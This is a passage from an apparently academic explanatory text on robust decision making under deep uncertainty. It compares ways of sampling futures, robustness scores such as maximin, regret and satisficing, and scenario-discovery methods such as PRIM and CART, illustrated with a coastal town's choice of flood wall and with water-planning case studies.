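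A distribution without a cut-off doesn't solve this. With a normal distribution, the highest of 100 draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. Two teams who agree about everything except sample size could report quite different worst cases for the same wall.

### Experiments on the choice of sample

McPhail and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the way states are sampled affects conclusions. They used the lake problem with five uncertain inputs, including the natural inflow of pollution and the rate at which the lake cleans itself. An optimisation program generated 4,611 policies, each a schedule of permitted pollution over a hundred years. They ran every policy in 18,000 states, divided into 300 sets of 20 to 100, and measured peak phosphorus, economic benefit, and the share of time the lake stayed below the critical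 level.

In each set McPhail and colleagues used, the states were spread evenly, clustered around four contrasting futures, or lined up from the most favourable conditions to the least. For each set, they gave every policy eleven robustness scores, such as its worst result, its average result, and the share of states in which it did acceptably.

The scores generally differed by more than 10 percent between layouts. The clustered layout differed most from the others, since a few clusters can miss whole levels of performance when a threshold divides good outcomes from bad. Economic benefit, which changes smoothly, was less sensitive to the layout. The layout usually affected the scores more than the number of states did.

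The ranking of the policies, however, mostly stayed the same. McPhail and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of policies that have the same order in both samples, subtracts the number that have opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1 to 1. With three policies and one pair reversed, it would be $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Most of their comparisons were close to 1. The exceptions were mainly scores that describe the shape of a policy's results, such as how lopsided they are.

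This is less reassuring than it looks, because Kendall's tau covers the whole list of policies and a council is choosing among the best few. The 4,611 policies form over ten million pairs, most of them between a clearly better policy and a clearly worse one, so the two best could change places without visibly affecting tau. McPhail and colleagues also expect their particular results to be specific to the lake.

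Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, simulated shortages for hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where older rights take priority over newer ones. They used four samples of river conditions: a neutral one around the recent historical record, one informed by climate projections, one informed by reconstructions of the river's distant past, and a neutral one wide enough to span the other three.

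The ranking of users by robustness and the factors that most influenced shortages differed between the four samples, and according to the earth-science magazine Eos, the differences could be stark. Planners use such analyses to decide what to monitor, so if the sample determines which factor looks important, a water agency may spend years measuring the wrong thing. Since nobody can say which sample is the most plausible, Quinn and colleagues advise planners to work with several competing hypotheses. The problem of choosing a sample returned when the US government selected river flows for its 2026 decision on the Colorado.

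Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, ran the whole RDM procedure four times on a system of reservoirs in Ethiopia, each time drawing the climate inputs from a different prior distribution: uniform, normal, and a version of each with an extended range. They treated two economic inputs in a similar way, and judged the reservoirs by the share of farmers' water demand they met and by net present value.

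The extended distributions gave lower robustness scores, as expected, because a wider range can include harsher futures. If the coastal town extended its uniform range so that it ran from zero to two metres, the share of states in which C holds would fall from 62.5 to 35 percent, even though the wall would be just as strong. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range sampled.

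Reis and Shortridge found that the choice of distribution can also change which failure conditions an analysis identifies. This is more surprising than the effect on scores, because Shortridge had argued in 2016 that the conditions in which a policy fails depend less on the prior distribution than its score does. That argument is plausible, since policy C fails above 0.7 metres however often the analysts sample that region. But analysts search for failure conditions in a finite set of runs, so what they find can depend on the distribution. Reis and Shortridge recommend extended uniform distributions. This seems sound for finding failures, because such a sample includes many harsh futures. It is weaker advice for scoring, where analysts still have to choose how far to extend the range.

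### Reweighting one sample

Reis and Shortridge had to repeat their analysis for each distribution. Ciullo and colleagues avoided this by running the model once with a uniform sample and then changing the weight of each run. If $h(s)$ is the probability density from which the analysts drew state $s$, and $q(s)$ is the density that somebody else believes in, the run gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{q(s)}{h(s)}$$

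Suppose the town has sampled sea-level rise uniformly from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, and a councillor prefers the triangular distribution. The town can reweight its existing runs, giving a weight of 2 to a run with a rise of 0.5 metres and a weight of 0.4 to one with a rise of 0.9 metres. The weighted share of states in which C floods then drops from 37.5 to about 22.5 percent, and the preferred wall changes from B to C.

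Ciullo and colleagues compared raising certain levees on the Po, strengthening them, and doing nothing, in a flood with an annual probability of 0.2 percent. They ran the model 4,500 times and scored each option by the probability that damage would stay below a threshold. They set the threshold so that damage would stay below it about three quarters of the time if nothing were done. Then they reweighted the runs to reflect 15 beliefs about the water level at which levees break.

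In one of the five flood-prone areas, strengthening came first under every belief. In another, strengthening came first in the uniform sample, with a score of 0.81 against 0.75 for each of the others, but raising the levees came first under all 15 beliefs. In two more areas the best option depended on the belief: raising was better if the levees were weak, and doing nothing was better if they were strong. (Doing nothing can win because a levee that holds in one place may send the water to the neighbours.)

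These results are more useful than a single ranking because they show the parties which disagreement matters. Engineers in the first area do not need to settle how strong the levees are, but those in the last two do.

Reweighting can't cover futures outside the original range, because there are no runs there to reweight. It also reduces the statistical value of the runs. Replacing a uniform distribution over two metres with one of Ciullo and colleagues' normal distributions, for a single stretch of levee, leaves 4,500 runs with roughly the value of 2,400. For ten independent stretches, they would have the value of about eight, because the weights multiply and a handful of runs dominate the result.

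### Starting from a best estimate

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, does without both a prior distribution and an outer limit. It starts from a best estimate of the uncertain inputs and considers a set of states around it, $U(\alpha)$, which grows as $\alpha$ increases. The user sets a minimum acceptable result, $f_{\min}$. The robustness of a policy is the largest $\alpha$ at which it still reaches that minimum in every state in the set:

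$$\hat{\alpha}(l) = \max\{\alpha : f(l,s) \ge f_{\min} \text{ for every } s \text{ in } U(\alpha)\}$$

Suppose the town's council requires a wall to repay its cost. With invented numbers, C does so if the sea rises by between 0.25 and 0.7 metres, and B does so if it rises by at least 0.4. If the estimated rise is 0.5 metres, C can tolerate an error of 0.2 metres and B an error of only 0.1, so C ranks higher under info-gap. B does better over the whole range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, repaying its cost in 75 percent of it, compared with 56 percent for C.

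The applied mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked info-gap on this point. Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be badly wrong, but $\hat{\alpha}$ depends only on the states around the estimate, out to the nearest failure. Sniedovich compares the calculation to a stability radius, an engineering measure of the smallest disturbance that can upset a system, and considers it unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. He has called info-gap "voodoo decision theory". He also argues that it is a version of maximin, the old rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case.

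Ben-Haim denies that info-gap is a worst-case method. He says its users look for a result that is good enough. He also argues that where uncertainty has no bounds, the worst case over all possibilities is unboundedly bad and can't guide anyone. Other defenders reply that an estimate, however poor, is still the best available, and that it helps to know how wrong it can be before a plan fails. They also value the calculation as a way to focus discussion.

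Sniedovich seems to be right about the mathematics, since the formula checks the worst state in each set. Ben-Haim also has a point about worst cases, since extending the town's range makes the worst case worse. In practice, giving the estimate a special place is probably justified for storm heights, where the town has long records, but probably not for the ice sheets, where a small change in the estimate can reverse the answer. If the estimate is 0.6 metres instead of 0.5, C tolerates an error of 0.1 and B 0.2, so info-gap now favours B.

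With several inputs, the user also has to decide how large an error in the discount rate is equivalent to an error of ten centimetres in the sea level, because that determines the shape of the set around the estimate. This judgement is much like the choice of ranges in RDM.

McPhail and colleagues left out scores that need a best estimate, citing Sniedovich's work on the advantages of testing the whole range. The two approaches can give similar results, as they did in 2012 when Hall and colleagues applied both to climate policy. Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite that comparison, but also one by Roach and colleagues, who found that info-gap and robust optimisation produced substantially different plans. The results are likely to be similar when the policies that work despite small errors in the estimate also work despite large ones. That isn't the case in the town, at least if the estimate is 0.5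 metres.

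## Scoring policies across the ensemble

Analysts rank the policies by reducing each policy's row in the results table to a single number, the robustness score. Two analysts who agree on every entry in the table can still recommend different policies if they calculate the score differently.

Five states are enough to show this for the town. They run from benign to severe, and the results are net benefits in millions of euros:

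| Policy | State 1 (benign) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new defences | 100 | 95 | 80 | 30 | −30 |
| B: high wall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C: moderate wall | 75 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 5 |

Under A the town saves the cost of a wall, but in state 5 the flood damage exceeds the value of the seafront. B is expensive and always holds. Here is how the policies do on the scores in common use, with the winner in bold (for regret, the lowest number wins):

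| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **55** | 30 | 51 |
| Worst result | −30 | **30** | 5 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 35 | 30 | **40** |
| Second-worst result | 30 | 30 | **45** |
| Average of the two worst | 0 | **30** | 25 |
| Largest regret | 60 | 70 | **25** |
| Share of states with at least 25 | 80% | **100%** | 80% |
| Share of states with at least 40 | 60% | 0% | **80%** |
| Share of states with at least 75 | **60%** | 0% | 20% |

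### Averages and worst cases

The mean adds up a policy's results and divides by the number of states, $n$:

$$\text{mean}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} f(l,s)$$

Scoring policies by their mean goes back to the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats cases as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The mean is risk-neutral, since a euro gained in a benign state offsets a euro lost in a severe one. A earns 70 million more than C over the first three states and 50 million less over the last two, so its mean is 4 million higher.

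The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from 1950, ignores everything except each policy's worst result:

$$\max_l\ \min_s\ f(l,s)$$

This rule is extremely cautious. It would still pick B if B yielded only 6 million in every state, even though C would then be far better in four states out of five. Such caution might suit a town that one bad flood would bankrupt. The opposite rule, maximax, compares only the best result of each policy and picks A.

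In the early 1950s the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the two, with a weight $\alpha$ for pessimism:

$$H(l) = \alpha \min_s f(l,s) + (1-\alpha)\max_s f(l,s)$$

A ranks first if $\alpha$ is below about 0.42, C from there to about 0.64, and B above that. It isn't obvious how a council would decide whether its pessimism is 0.4 or 0.5. The documentation for one software library, *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, gives a default weight of 0.5, so a town that left the setting alone would get C, the moderate wall. Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes, so a wall that yielded 75 million in state 1 and 5 million in each of the others would tie with C.

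Percentiles are less sensitive to a single extreme state. A policy equals or beats its 10th-percentile result in about nine states out of ten. With only five states, the second-worst result serves a similar purpose, and C has the best one. But a percentile doesn't reflect how bad the results below it are. A's second-worst result would still be 30 if state 5 cost the town 3 billion.

An average of the worst results avoids this. If $f_{(1)}$ is a policy's worst result, $f_{(2)}$ its second worst, and so on, the average of the worst $k$ is

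$$T_k(l) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{(i)}(l)$$

The mean of a policy's $k$ worst results is known in finance as conditional value at risk. With $k=1$ it gives the same answer as maximin, and with $k=n$ it is the mean across all futures. In the town example, B scores best when $k$ is 1 or 2, C when it is 3 or 4, and A when it is 5. This seems a better way to adjust for caution than Hurwicz's weight, because it uses all of the $k$ worst results and because a council can understand "the worst fifth of futures".

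Some analysts also penalize variation, because they consider a policy robust if its results hardly change from state to state. Combining variation with the mean can lower a policy's score when one of its results improves. Suppose the town scores each policy by its mean minus its standard deviation, which gives B a score of 30. If B's yield in state 1 rises to 100, its mean rises to 44, but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 28, so its score falls to 16.

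McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), point out this flaw and discuss a score that counts only bad variation. It adds up how far each result below a policy's own median falls short of that median, which gives 160 for A, 70 for C and 0 for B. However, a wall that lost 100 million in every state would also score 0. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five scores on a policy for moving Europe towards sustainable energy, and recommended reporting the mean and the spread as two numbers. Reporting them separately avoids both problems, but somebody still has to decide how much average benefit to give up for a steadier result.

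### Regret

Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed in 1951 comparing policies by regret, their shortfall from the best compared policy in each state:

$$R(l,s) = \max_k f(k,s) - f(l,s)$$

The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the town, the best results in the five states are 100, 95, 80, 45 and 30, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Largest |
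|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 25 | **25** |

C is the best policy in only one state, but in the others it is at most 25 million behind the best. A's regret is largest in a severe future because it builds too little, while B's is largest in a benign future because it builds too much.

Now suppose a councillor proposes D, moving the seafront district inland. D yields 0 in each of the first three states, 20 in state 4 and 100 in state 5. It raises the best available result in state 5 from 30 to 100 and changes nothing in the other columns:

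| Policy | Regret in state 5, without D | Regret in state 5, with D | Largest regret, without D | Largest regret, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 130 | 60 | 130 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 70 | **70** |
| C | 25 | 95 | **25** | 95 |
| D | – | 0 | – | 100 |

Proposing relocation has changed the winner from the moderate wall to B, the high wall, even though the town has not chosen relocation and the three original policies yield exactly what they did before.

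The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Many decision theorists hold that if C is better than B, adding a third option that nobody chooses should not make B better than C. A diner who prefers fish to chicken, but orders chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has beef, seems confused. The rule can also be manipulated, since a supporter of the high wall could propose relocation just to defeat the moderate wall.

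Comparing the policies in pairs makes the problem worse. If the council compares D with B alone, D's largest regret is 30 and B's is 70, so D wins. D also beats C (75 against 95) and A (100 against 130). Relocation therefore wins every pairwise comparison under minimax regret, but ranks third when the council compares all four policies. A council using this rule could move the district if it votes on two options at a time, but would build the high wall if it considers them all together.

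Defenders of regret can reply that D is relevant. Before anyone proposed it, the best the town could get in state 5 was 30 million, so C's result of 5 million was a modest shortfall. Once relocation is possible, a council that builds C and meets state 5 has passed up 95 million. In the lecture slides *Regret Robustness with Discrete Uncertainty*, Lendl argues that people often judge a decision after they know which scenario occurred, by comparing it with the best decision for that scenario. A public agency has good reason to expect to be judged this way.

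Regret also counts both needless action and failure to act as mistakes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the example of choosing between watching a patient at risk of an illness and treating the patient aggressively. Treatment does more to prevent the illness or make it milder, but it can have side effects. The worst case under either option is probably that the patient falls ill, so maximin favours treatment if it helps the sick at all, regardless of its effects on people who would have stayed healthy. Minimax regret compares the harm of treating someone who would have stayed healthy with the harm of only watching someone who falls ill.

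This defence works if the menu contains the options the town could really adopt. It is weaker in a typical RDM study, where a computer search may generate hundreds of policies and analysts add more each time they revise the plans. The benchmark then depends partly on how long the search ran. As a precaution, analysts can leave out of the benchmark any policy the town could not carry out, and report whether the top-ranked policy changes when one of the others is removed. They can also measure every policy against a benchmark that stays the same as the menu grows, though they then have to justify that benchmark.

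The set of policies being compared affects their ranking only because the rule uses the largest regret. The average regrets in the original table are 15 for A, 40 for B and 19 for C, each equal to 70 (the average of the best results) minus the policy's mean. Adding D would increase all three by the same 14 million. Average regret therefore always ranks policies in the same order as the mean, and this order can differ from the ranking by largest regret. The two rankings differ in the town example and in a worked example in the university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*. A study that reports "regret" needs to specify which version it used.

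### The satisficing share

The last three rows of the table of scores use a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon observed in the 1950s that people often look for an option that meets their requirements and don't search for the best one, which he called satisficing. Martin Starr, an operational researcher, turned this into a score in the early 1960s, known as the domain criterion. It measures how much of the space of possible futures a policy can cope with. With a finite sample, analysts use the share of states in which the policy reaches the threshold $f_{\min}$:

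$$S(l) = \frac{\text{number of states with } f(l,s) \ge f_{\min}}{n}$$

This score is easy to explain, because a council can understand "the wall pays off in 80 percent of the futures we tested" without any statistics. But it ignores the size of a failure. At a threshold of 25, A and C both score 80 percent, although A's one failure costs the town 30 million and C's still leaves it with 5 million.

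Which policy wins also depends largely on the threshold. B wins alone at thresholds above 5 million and up to 30 million, and C wins above 30 and up to 45 million. A and C tie above 45 and up to 60 million, and A wins at any higher threshold that some policy can reach. If a council raised its requirement from 30 to 31 million, the high wall's score would drop from 100 percent to zero.

McPhail and colleagues hold that a higher threshold makes the score more risk-averse. In the town, however, the most demanding threshold favours the policy with no defences, so a council that sets an ambitious target to be safe may get the riskiest plan. This happens because, once the threshold is so high that every policy fails in the severe states, those states no longer distinguish the policies, and the policy that does best in the benign states scores highest.

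### Why scores agree or disagree

McPhail and colleagues break the calculation of every score into three steps. Analysts first transform the results, for instance into regrets or into passes and failures. They then select which states to include, and finally summarise the transformed results for those states in one number.

| Score | Transform | Select | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No change | All states | Mean |
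| Maximin | No change | Worst state | Not needed |
| Hurwicz | No change | Best and worst | Weighted mean |
| Minimax regret | Regret | State with the largest regret | Not needed |
| 90th-percentile regret | Regret | State at the 90th percentile | Not needed |
| Satisficing share | Pass or fail | All states | Mean |

They expect two scores to rank a pair of policies the same way if the scores share most of these steps, or if one policy consistently beats the other in the states the scores use. They also say that if one policy is better in every state, all scores will rank the two the same way. That is true of the mean and maximin, but not of scores that penalise variation, as the improvement to B showed.

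To test the scheme, they took three existing planning problems and calculated how often two scores put a pair of policies in the same order. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans for desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes in 125 scenarios. The second was Lake Como in Italy, where an operator has to keep the lake low to prevent floods and high to store water for irrigation, with 19 operating policies in 28 scenarios. The third was the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on a branch of the Rhine in the Netherlands, with 11 flood protection plans in 3,000 scenarios. These are some of the results, as percentages of pairs:

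| Scores compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Mean and maximin | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximax and minimax regret | 92 | 50 | 78 | 96 | 71 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Mean and shortfall below own median | 67 | 92 | 11 | 87 | 78 |

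For floods at Lake Como, an optimist's and a pessimist's rankings agree on about half the pairs of policies, as two unrelated rankings without ties would, so you can't predict one from the other. On the Waas, the same two scores agree on 95 percent of pairs for damage, so a policy that does well in good futures usually does well in bad ones too, and the choice of score matters much less.

Adelaide's figures for maximin are low because many of the plans meet demand in no year of the worst scenario, so they tie with a worst result of zero. Maximin can't be used to distinguish between plans when most of them fail in the worst future. Minimax regret still can, because it depends on states in which the choice of plan makes a difference.

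The table also casts doubt on calling minimax regret cautious. McPhail and colleagues give it their highest rating for risk aversion, the same as maximin, though they admit that the ratings are subjective. In Adelaide, however, it agrees with maximax on 92 percent of pairs, while for floods at Lake Como it does so on only 50 percent. How cautious the rule is seems to depend on the problem. The largest regrets arise in the futures where policies differ most, so the rule is optimistic if those futures are good and pessimistic if they are bad.

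The lowest figure in the table, 11 percent, is for irrigation at Lake Como, where the score that adds up shortfalls below a policy's own median ranks the policies in nearly the reverse order to the mean. McPhail and colleagues attribute this to climate change. Less snow in the Alps makes the lake harder to fill for the summer, by an amount that varies between scenarios, and operating policies respond differently. A policy that normally delivers plenty of water may also drop further below its median in bad scenarios.

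McPhail and colleagues conclude that the third step, how a score summarises the results, most affects agreement. This conclusion depends partly on their decision to group scores that average many states with scores that use only one. The worst disagreements involve measures of the shape of the results, such as how sharply they peak around the middle, which few councils would use to choose a wall. Among the scores a council might actually use, the second step probably matters more, judging by the gap between maximin and maximax. McPhail and colleagues also leave the satisficing share out of their comparison of rankings.

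Two scores can order most pairs of policies the same way and still disagree about which policy is best. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two regret scores with two satisficing scores for four neighbouring water utilities in North Carolina, and found that different scores led to substantially different plans. According to *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (Bonham and colleagues, 2024), the best plan on one of the regret scores was among the worst on a satisficing score.

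The utilities had three requirements: reliability above 99 percent, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20 percent of years, and a worst-case cost below 5 percent. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that only one of the four scores led to a plan that met all three. That score, multivariate satisficing, is the share of states in which a plan meets every requirement at once. The comparison is a little circular, because the score is based on the same requirements used to judge the chosen plan. Even so, it shows that ranking plans by regret can lead to one that fails firm requirements.

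Analysts can also use a score to predict what a decision maker will do. In 2016, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti used the 19 policies and 28 scenarios for Lake Como to compare five scores: the mean, maximin, maximax, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. They found that analysts who misjudge the lake operator's attitude to risk generally underestimate how well the system will perform. Analysts can therefore mistake the effect of this error for an effect of the climate.

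### Choosing a score and reporting disagreement

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a score that fits the decision. If there is a hard limit, such as a city's demand for water or a fixed budget, the satisficing share is the natural choice. If the main worry is paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary, they suggest regret. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the score should give to harsh states. This advice doesn't settle the choice for the town, because the council worries about both wasting money and losing the seafront, and it may not have a natural threshold.

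People who disagree about the future may also disagree about which score to use. There is a reasonable argument for each score, so a council can't dismiss the ones it dislikes as mistakes. In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) warn of overfitting to one criterion and propose testing the choice made under it against the others. In the town, A has the best mean, but its worst result is 60 million below B's. B has the best worst result, but its mean is 25 million below A's and its largest regret is 45 million above C's. C's mean is 4 million below A's, and its worst result is 25 million below B's. C looks like the safest choice on this test, but choosing it for that reason amounts to applying a minimax rule to the scores themselves.

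Analysts must also decide whether to choose a score before or after seeing the results. McPhail and others published a questionnaire in 2021 for choosing one beforehand. It asks whether a meaningful threshold exists and how much risk people will accept, then recommends a score. Bonham and colleagues object that people often don't know what they want until they see what is possible. They cite a workshop in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policies after seeing trade-offs between four objectives instead of two.

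Bonham and colleagues tested 463 sets of rules for cutting water deliveries from Lake Mead, the large reservoir on the Colorado River, when its level falls. They ran each set in 500 states of the world and calculated eight types of score for each of eight objectives. They began with satisficing, using three requirements from an earlier study. Lake Mead had to be below 1,000 feet above sea level less than 10 percent of the time, and Lake Powell upstream below 3,490 feet less than 5 percent of the time. The average yearly cut in deliveries had to be under 600,000 acre-feet, or about 0.7 cubic kilometres.

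Bonham and colleagues kept the 14 policies that met each requirement in at least 70 percent of states and that no other policy beat on all three shares. When they compared the worst results of these 14, they found that five had a worst yearly cut roughly a million acre-feet larger than the others did. An analyst who looked only at the satisficing share could have recommended one of the five without knowing this. The researchers removed the five, compared the remaining nine by average regret, and picked four to discuss further: one that kept more water in the reservoirs, one with small average cuts, and two in between.

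They scored the three requirements separately, whereas Herman and colleagues recommend scoring them together. Suppose a policy meets each requirement in 70 percent of states. It meets all three in 70 percent if the failures all occur in the same states, but in only 10 percent if no two failures occur in the same state. Separate scores show which requirement a policy fails most often, but they can make the policy look much safer than it is.

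When parties look at many scores before choosing, they can see which policy each score favours and pick the score that suits them, a drawback that Bonham and colleagues don't discuss. Lempert and colleagues feared that parties would pick probabilities in the same way. The web application that Bonham and colleagues built for the study logs every filter a user applies, so others can at least see how somebody arrived at a short list. It would also help if the parties wrote down in advance which outcomes they could not accept.

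When councillors disagree, it may be better to report what each policy gives up than to report its scores. They are unlikely to persuade each other by arguing about maximin and the mean, but they can discuss what they would give up. If the town cannot afford to lose money in any state, it cannot choose A. It then has to decide whether to build wall B instead of wall C, giving up 21 million on average to be 25 million better off in the most severe state.

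## Finding where a policy fails and improving it

If the moderate wall fails in 20 percent of the futures, the council will want to know which ones. Scenario discovery is the usual way to find out. Analysts label every simulation run as a pass or a failure, then use an algorithm to search for a simple set of conditions that most of the failures meet and most of the passes don't. RAND researchers developed the technique in the 2000s.

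Analysts can also search for the conditions under which a policy succeeds. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) gives the example of Sacramento's 2016 transport plan, which had to meet goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The futures in which the plan met all these goals differed from the rest mainly in the fuel efficiency of cars and in how strongly economic growth and the cost of driving affected how much people drove.

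### Coverage and density

Suppose the top of the town's moderate wall (C) is 3.2 metres above today's sea level. A run fails if the sea-level rise plus the height of the worst storm exceeds 3.2 metres. With a 2.5-metre storm, C therefore copes with a rise of up to 0.7 metres, as in the earlier example. The analysts draw the rise uniformly from 0.2 to 1.0 metres and the storm height uniformly from 1.0 to 3.0 metres. They also vary the building cost and the discount rate, which don't affect flooding. The town floods in 200 of 1,000 runs.

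An engineer suggests that the trouble starts when the sea rises by more than 0.6 metres and the storm is higher than 2.3. Analysts call such a set of limits a box, because it marks out a rectangle on a graph of the two inputs. In this sample the box holds 180 runs, 150 of them failures. (The average over many samples would be 175 and 147.) Two percentages describe how good the box is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

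$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}} = \frac{150}{180} \approx 83\%$$

The box misses 50 failures, such as a 0.4-metre rise with a 2.9-metre storm. It also includes 30 passes, such as a 0.65-metre rise with a 2.4-metre storm. A larger box would usually have higher coverage and lower density. The third criterion is interpretability, which analysts usually judge by the number of boxes and the number of inputs each one restricts. Adding boxes or restrictions can improve coverage and density, but a council is unlikely to remember a scenario with seven conditions.

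### The Patient Rule Induction Method

The engineer had to guess the limits. The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999, finds them by trimming the sample a little at a time. According to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, it is still the predominant algorithm for this purpose. It works like this:

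1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, try removing a thin slice of runs with the lowest values, and then a thin slice with the highest.
3. Keep the one removal that most raises the failure rate among the remaining runs.
4. Repeat with the smaller box until only a set minimum of runs is left.
5. Try adding slices back at the edges, in case the box has become too small in some direction.
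6. Look back over all the boxes along the way and choose one.

Suppose each slice contains a tenth of the remaining runs. The lowest tenth of storms contains no failures, so removing it leaves 200 failures in 900 runs, a rate of 22.2 percent. Removing the lowest tenth of sea-level rises loses two failures and gives 22.0 percent. A slice from either end of the building costs takes about 20 failures with it, which leaves the rate at 20 percent. PRIM therefore removes the lowest storms. It does the same eight more times before it removes any low sea-level rises, and from then on it alternates between the two. The average results for some of the boxes are:

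| Slices removed | Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 9 | Storm above 2.23 m | 387 | 200 | 100% | 52% |
| 12 | Storm above 2.30 m, rise above 0.35 m | 282 | 189 | 95% | 67% |
| 16 | Storm above 2.44 m, rise above 0.48 m | 185 | 159 | 80% | 86% |
| 20 | Storm above 2.54 m, rise above 0.57 m | 122 | 119 | 60% | 98% |

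The box after 16 slices has higher coverage and density than the engineer's. Choosing between it and the box after 12 slices is a matter of judgement. The 12-slice box is larger and misses only 11 failures, but it includes 93 passes. It might suit a council that wants to know when to be alert, while a council that wants a clear explanation of what goes wrong might prefer the smaller box.

The method is "patient" because each step removes such a thin slice that later steps can make up for a poor cut. Thinner slices are usually better, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that they can lead PRIM to trim the ends of an input's range without good reason. If many failures lie outside the chosen box, analysts can set aside the runs inside it and search the rest for a second box.

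### Trees and regression

A classification tree divides up the whole space instead of isolating one part of it. The best-known version, CART, makes the single cut that best separates failures from passes, then cuts each part again. It usually measures separation by Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate in a part. Impurity is zero when every run in the part has the same result. For the town, impurity starts at $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The best first cut is at a storm height of about 2.5 metres, with 28 failures in the 750 runs below it and 172 in the 250 above. This halves the average impurity to 0.16.

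CART needs less human judgement than PRIM, but it tends to produce many small regions. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that CART often has better coverage and density, while studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. Kwakkel (2018), in *a generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that analysts want high coverage, high density and an interpretable result, but each algorithm optimizes only one measure (density for PRIM, purity for CART) and leaves the other goals until afterwards.

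Both also describe failures by separate limits on each input, which doesn't fit the town. C fails when the rise and the storm height add up to more than 3.2 metres, so the true boundary is a sloping line, and any box will cut across it. Logistic regression can follow the slope. It estimates the probability of failure as

$$P(\text{fail}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2)}}$$

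where $x_1$ is the rise, $x_2$ is the storm height, and the analysts fit the three coefficients to the runs. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the probability depends only on the sum of the two heights. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, warns that people may misread this figure. It is the probability that the wall fails given a certain rise and storm, and has nothing to do with how likely that rise and storm are.

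PCA-PRIM, a variant of PRIM, rotates the axes before drawing the box. It can handle a sloping boundary, but the result is harder to explain, and it works poorly with categorical inputs, such as a choice between two flood models. Ter Horst and colleagues tested HHCART(D), a tree that makes slanted cuts, on artificial shapes with known boundaries, and it did no better than PRIM or CART. An easier solution is for the town's analysts to add the two heights together and give PRIM the total water level as an input. The single condition "above 3.2 metres" then has 100 percent coverage and density. This only works if somebody understands the model well enough to think of combining the heights.

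The most flexible methods combine the predictions of many trees. Bonham compared one of them, a random forest, with logistic regression on an artificial problem, fitting both to 80 percent of the runs and testing them on the other 20 percent. The forest correctly classified all the runs used for fitting, compared with 78 percent for the regression, but only 72 percent of the test runs, compared with 73 percent. Bonham deliberately made the underlying relationship linear, so the result doesn't show that regression is generally as accurate, but it does show that a near-perfect fit doesn't guarantee equally accurate predictions on new runs. A later version of this work, *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2024), compares methods by interpretability and flexibility as well as accuracy, and relates interpretability to the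 purpose of the analysis. An analyst deciding which inputs to study further can use a random forest. For a public debate, Bonham recommends something simpler, such as PRIM. The US government's 2026 analysis of the Colorado River simplified further by using PRIM with only one variable.

### Checking a box

PRIM can restrict an input that has nothing to do with failure, because a slice of that input's range happens to contain few failures. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert addressed this problem in a 2010 paper that set the pattern for later studies. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used EMA Workbench software library, repeats the analysis on their data. The data consist of 882 runs of an energy model with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 of the runs are of interest.

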